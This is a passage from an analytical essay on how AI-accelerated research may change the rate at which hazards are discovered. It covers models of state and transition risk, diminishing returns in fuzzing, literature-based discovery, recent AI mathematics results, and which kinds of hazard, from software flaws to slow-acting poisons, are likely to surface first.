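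If 50 of the 1,000 hazards in the model have no repair, searchers would find half of them in about 14 years at the slow rate and about 17 months at the fast rate. For accidental harms, finding the hazard earlier is nearly all gain, because people can start avoiding it sooner. For harms that someone could cause deliberately, finding the hazard later might have been better, provided that people used the extra years to build general protections and nobody hostile was searching. The worst case would be a hazard that people could not repair, replace or avoid, like the cheap bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment.

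### Whether faster growth lowers total risk

The economic argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) suggests that speeding up technology would make the world safer in the long run. The paper considers the risk that people cause human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. It distinguishes *state risk*, which comes from having a certain level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing something new. Nuclear arsenals create state risk for as long as they exist, while a draw from Bostrom's urn is a transition risk.

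State risk builds up with time. If the yearly risk is δ, the chance of surviving is e^(−X), where X is the sum of δ over all the years. For a dangerous stage of technology that carries a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and lasts 100 years, X is 0.1 and the chance of surviving is about 90 per cent. Developing twice as fast would shorten the stage to 50 years and raise the chance to about 95 per cent. If development stopped at that stage, a catastrophe would eventually be certain, because X would grow without limit.

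This works only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows, and faster growth may bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner hope the risk will fall because, as people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, which the two think the economic evidence supports.

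In their illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and rises for about 25 years before falling, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several of the inputs to make the example clear, so the 0.7-point gain is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

For transition risk, by contrast, the effect of acceleration depends on how yearly risk grows with the speed of research. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, however many others are under way, the number of hazards per discovery is fixed, and acceleration brings the same experiments forward without changing the total risk. If doubling the speed of research more than doubles the yearly risk, acceleration increases the total. A backlog could cause this, because institutions would be busier when the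 twentieth hazard of the year appeared than when the second did. If doubling the speed less than doubles the yearly risk, acceleration reduces the total. This could happen if one safety measure covered many experiments, as testing sewage for new diseases does, but not if every laboratory had to buy its own safety equipment.

In an updated abstract for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, goes too far in taking this to mean that slowing down usually makes the world less safe, because a passage it quotes from the paper warns that faster growth can also increase transition risk. The 2024 version of the paper also states that its argument is not a case against regulating risky technology, since much of the benefit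 of growth comes from stricter regulation arriving sooner.

The argument assumes that protection speeds up along with everything else, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does not. In their example, the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and protective measures divide it by (1 + t)^2 on a timetable that research cannot change. If k is 0.5, the hazard rate summed over all time, X, is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If faster research raises k to 1.5, X grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero.

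Nielsen does not discuss the paper but makes an argument that implies this example is closer to the real world, because defences against many new threats develop only as fast as institutions act. Nielsen expects markets to supply safety quickly where customers see the harm at once. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets do much worse with harms that appear late or fall on other people.

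The histories of older hazards partly support both sides. Rich countries phased out CFCs before poorer ones, and European countries have withdrawn many more harmful medicines than African countries have, as one would expect if wealth makes countries safer. But the United States was already one of the richest countries in the 1920s, and its protection lag for leaded petrol was still 74 years. Wealth probably makes countries safer, but it has taken decades to do so, and AI could speed up discovery within a few years.

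*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction. This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, which depends on the risk falling later, because nothing in this scenario makes it fall. The dispute is therefore less about the mathematics than about whether anyone will act to reduce the risk.

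### More machines or better methods

The backlog model gave every hazard the same chance of discovery, so doubling the search rate nearly doubled the early finds. Real searches can slow down much sooner. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied automated testing of almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. It found that twice as many machines would find the same flaws in half the time, but that finding each additional flaw within a fixed time needed exponentially more machines.

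The researchers simulated thousands of machines by recording when each find happened in ordinary runs and dividing those times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines cooperate perfectly, so real ones would do somewhat worse. In tests on 25 programs with known flaws, each doubling of machines added about the same number of finds, and this pattern explained over 97 per cent of the variation.

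Reid (2020), in the reading notes *Fuzzing*, quotes a comparison of finding flaws to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get and each new one takes longer. If 100 flaws each turn up once in 1,000 random inputs, another 100 once in 10,000, another 100 once in 100,000, and so on, then every tenfold increase in inputs finds roughly 100 more flaws.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google, no longer finding flaws with 25,000 machines, runs 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. Once Google has fixed these, an attacker with the same tool and 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month. It is therefore hard to overtake a defender who searches first and fixes the flaws found. Searching first helps much less if the flaws are left unfixed, because finding them again takes little computing power.

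The law applies to a fixed tool, and a better AI model is a different tool. A model that can follow what the code is meant to do may easily find a flaw that random inputs would almost never trigger. The jump in flaws found between OpenAI's two searches of the Linux kernel is hard to explain by extra computing alone.

Each new model may still face diminishing returns. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that every gain in ability makes some previously undiscoverable flaws findable and exposes harder ones behind them. AISLE's business is finding flaws, so it has an interest in the view that discovery will stay difficult, but the history of testing supports that view, since a decade of automated analysis has not exhausted the flaws in OpenSSL. Better models probably escape diminishing returns for a while after they arrive, and if new ones keep coming every few months,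 the slowdown may be hard to see. Running one unchanged model on the same code with several budgets would test directly for the slowdown.

### What published work already implies

Some discoveries can be made by reading two sets of papers together, without any new observations. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called these "undiscovered public knowledge". For fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, one set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with the syndrome tend to have thicker blood and stickier platelets.

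When one set of papers showed that A affects B and another showed that B matters for C, Swanson inferred that A may affect C. In 1988 he used this method to link magnesium with migraine through 11 indirect connections. The method produces only hypotheses, because A's effect on B may be too small to matter for C, or something else may cancel it.

AI systems can apply this method to far more papers than any person could read, but a million papers make about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a billion contains a real and important connection, there are 500 to find. A system that wrongly flags one pair in a million would also produce about 500,000 false leads. The usefulness of such a search will therefore depend mainly on how easily people can check the results.

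Checking a proposed connection can be quick. For the encryption scheme SIKE, a program confirmed the break in about an hour. If an AI system had proposed a thousand connections for SIKE and 999 were wrong, testing them all might still have been feasible, whereas testing a thousand proposed treatments on patients would not be.

### The acceleration in mathematics

Mathematics has sped up more visibly than any other science because computers can check proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. If every problem on the list were equally likely to be resolved, the discovery rate would be about 0.77 per problem per year, which is higher than the fast rate in the backlog model.

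The cost per result has also become low. Willison (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical results, but noted that the company had not said how many problems it had tried at that price without success. For a larger release in October, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 per cent. It puts the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Sixty-three per cent of the results were full solutions and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for counterexamples.

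These discoveries have revealed few hazards so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 results, although he expected their ideas to lead to useful applications once people understood them. This fits the distinction between rates per discovery and per year, since a field can make discoveries much faster and still reveal few hazards each year if few of its discoveries are hazardous. Cryptography is the exception. Willison also reported that Anthropic had used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses for about $100,000 of computing, and by December two companies had found weaknesses serious enough to speed up a change of standards.

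No comparable count exists for chemistry, medicine or biology, so nobody can say exactly how far they lag behind. Researchers in these fields still have to wait for results, even with AI. For example, a model can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but it doesn't make cells grow faster.

### Which hazards would surface first

Faster reasoning should reveal hazards roughly in order of how quickly someone can check them. Flaws in software and cryptography come first and have already begun to appear in large numbers. Errors in published safety calculations could follow, at least where the physics is well understood and the inputs are known.

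Some harms are recorded before anyone notices them, as happened with the interaction between paroxetine and pravastatin and with the mesothelioma cases in a London hospital's files. AI could reveal such harms years sooner if hospitals and companies share their records, though arranging access to the data may take longer than analyzing it.

Finding hazards that nobody has recorded requires new measurements. A short laboratory test can reveal that a chemical is acutely poisonous, and automation could make such tests faster. Harm from low doses takes longer to detect because researchers have to follow many people and compare them with others. Needleman and his colleagues had to measure children's lead levels and test the children to find lead's effect on their scores, which they could not have learned by reading about chemistry.

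Scientists can sometimes recognize a hazard before any harm is visible, as they did with CFCs. An AI system that combined what chemists knew about the gases and the stratosphere might have reached Molina and Rowland's conclusion earlier. AI is likely to produce many more warnings like this, and most will reach governments before there is proof either way. The delay in responding would then depend on how willing governments are to act on a good argument.

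The order matters because the hazards that come first are mostly ones attackers can use. Finding them quickly helps only if defenders also repair them quickly, and the Glasswing figures show that they often do not. Accidental poisons, where early discovery does the most good and the least harm, will tend to come last. If a fibre went on sale in 2026 and caused disease as slowly as asbestos causes mesothelioma, typical cases would appear around 2066. A model might identify the fibre's resemblance to asbestos much sooner, but regulators would then have to decide, before anyone had fallen ill, whether to restrict it.
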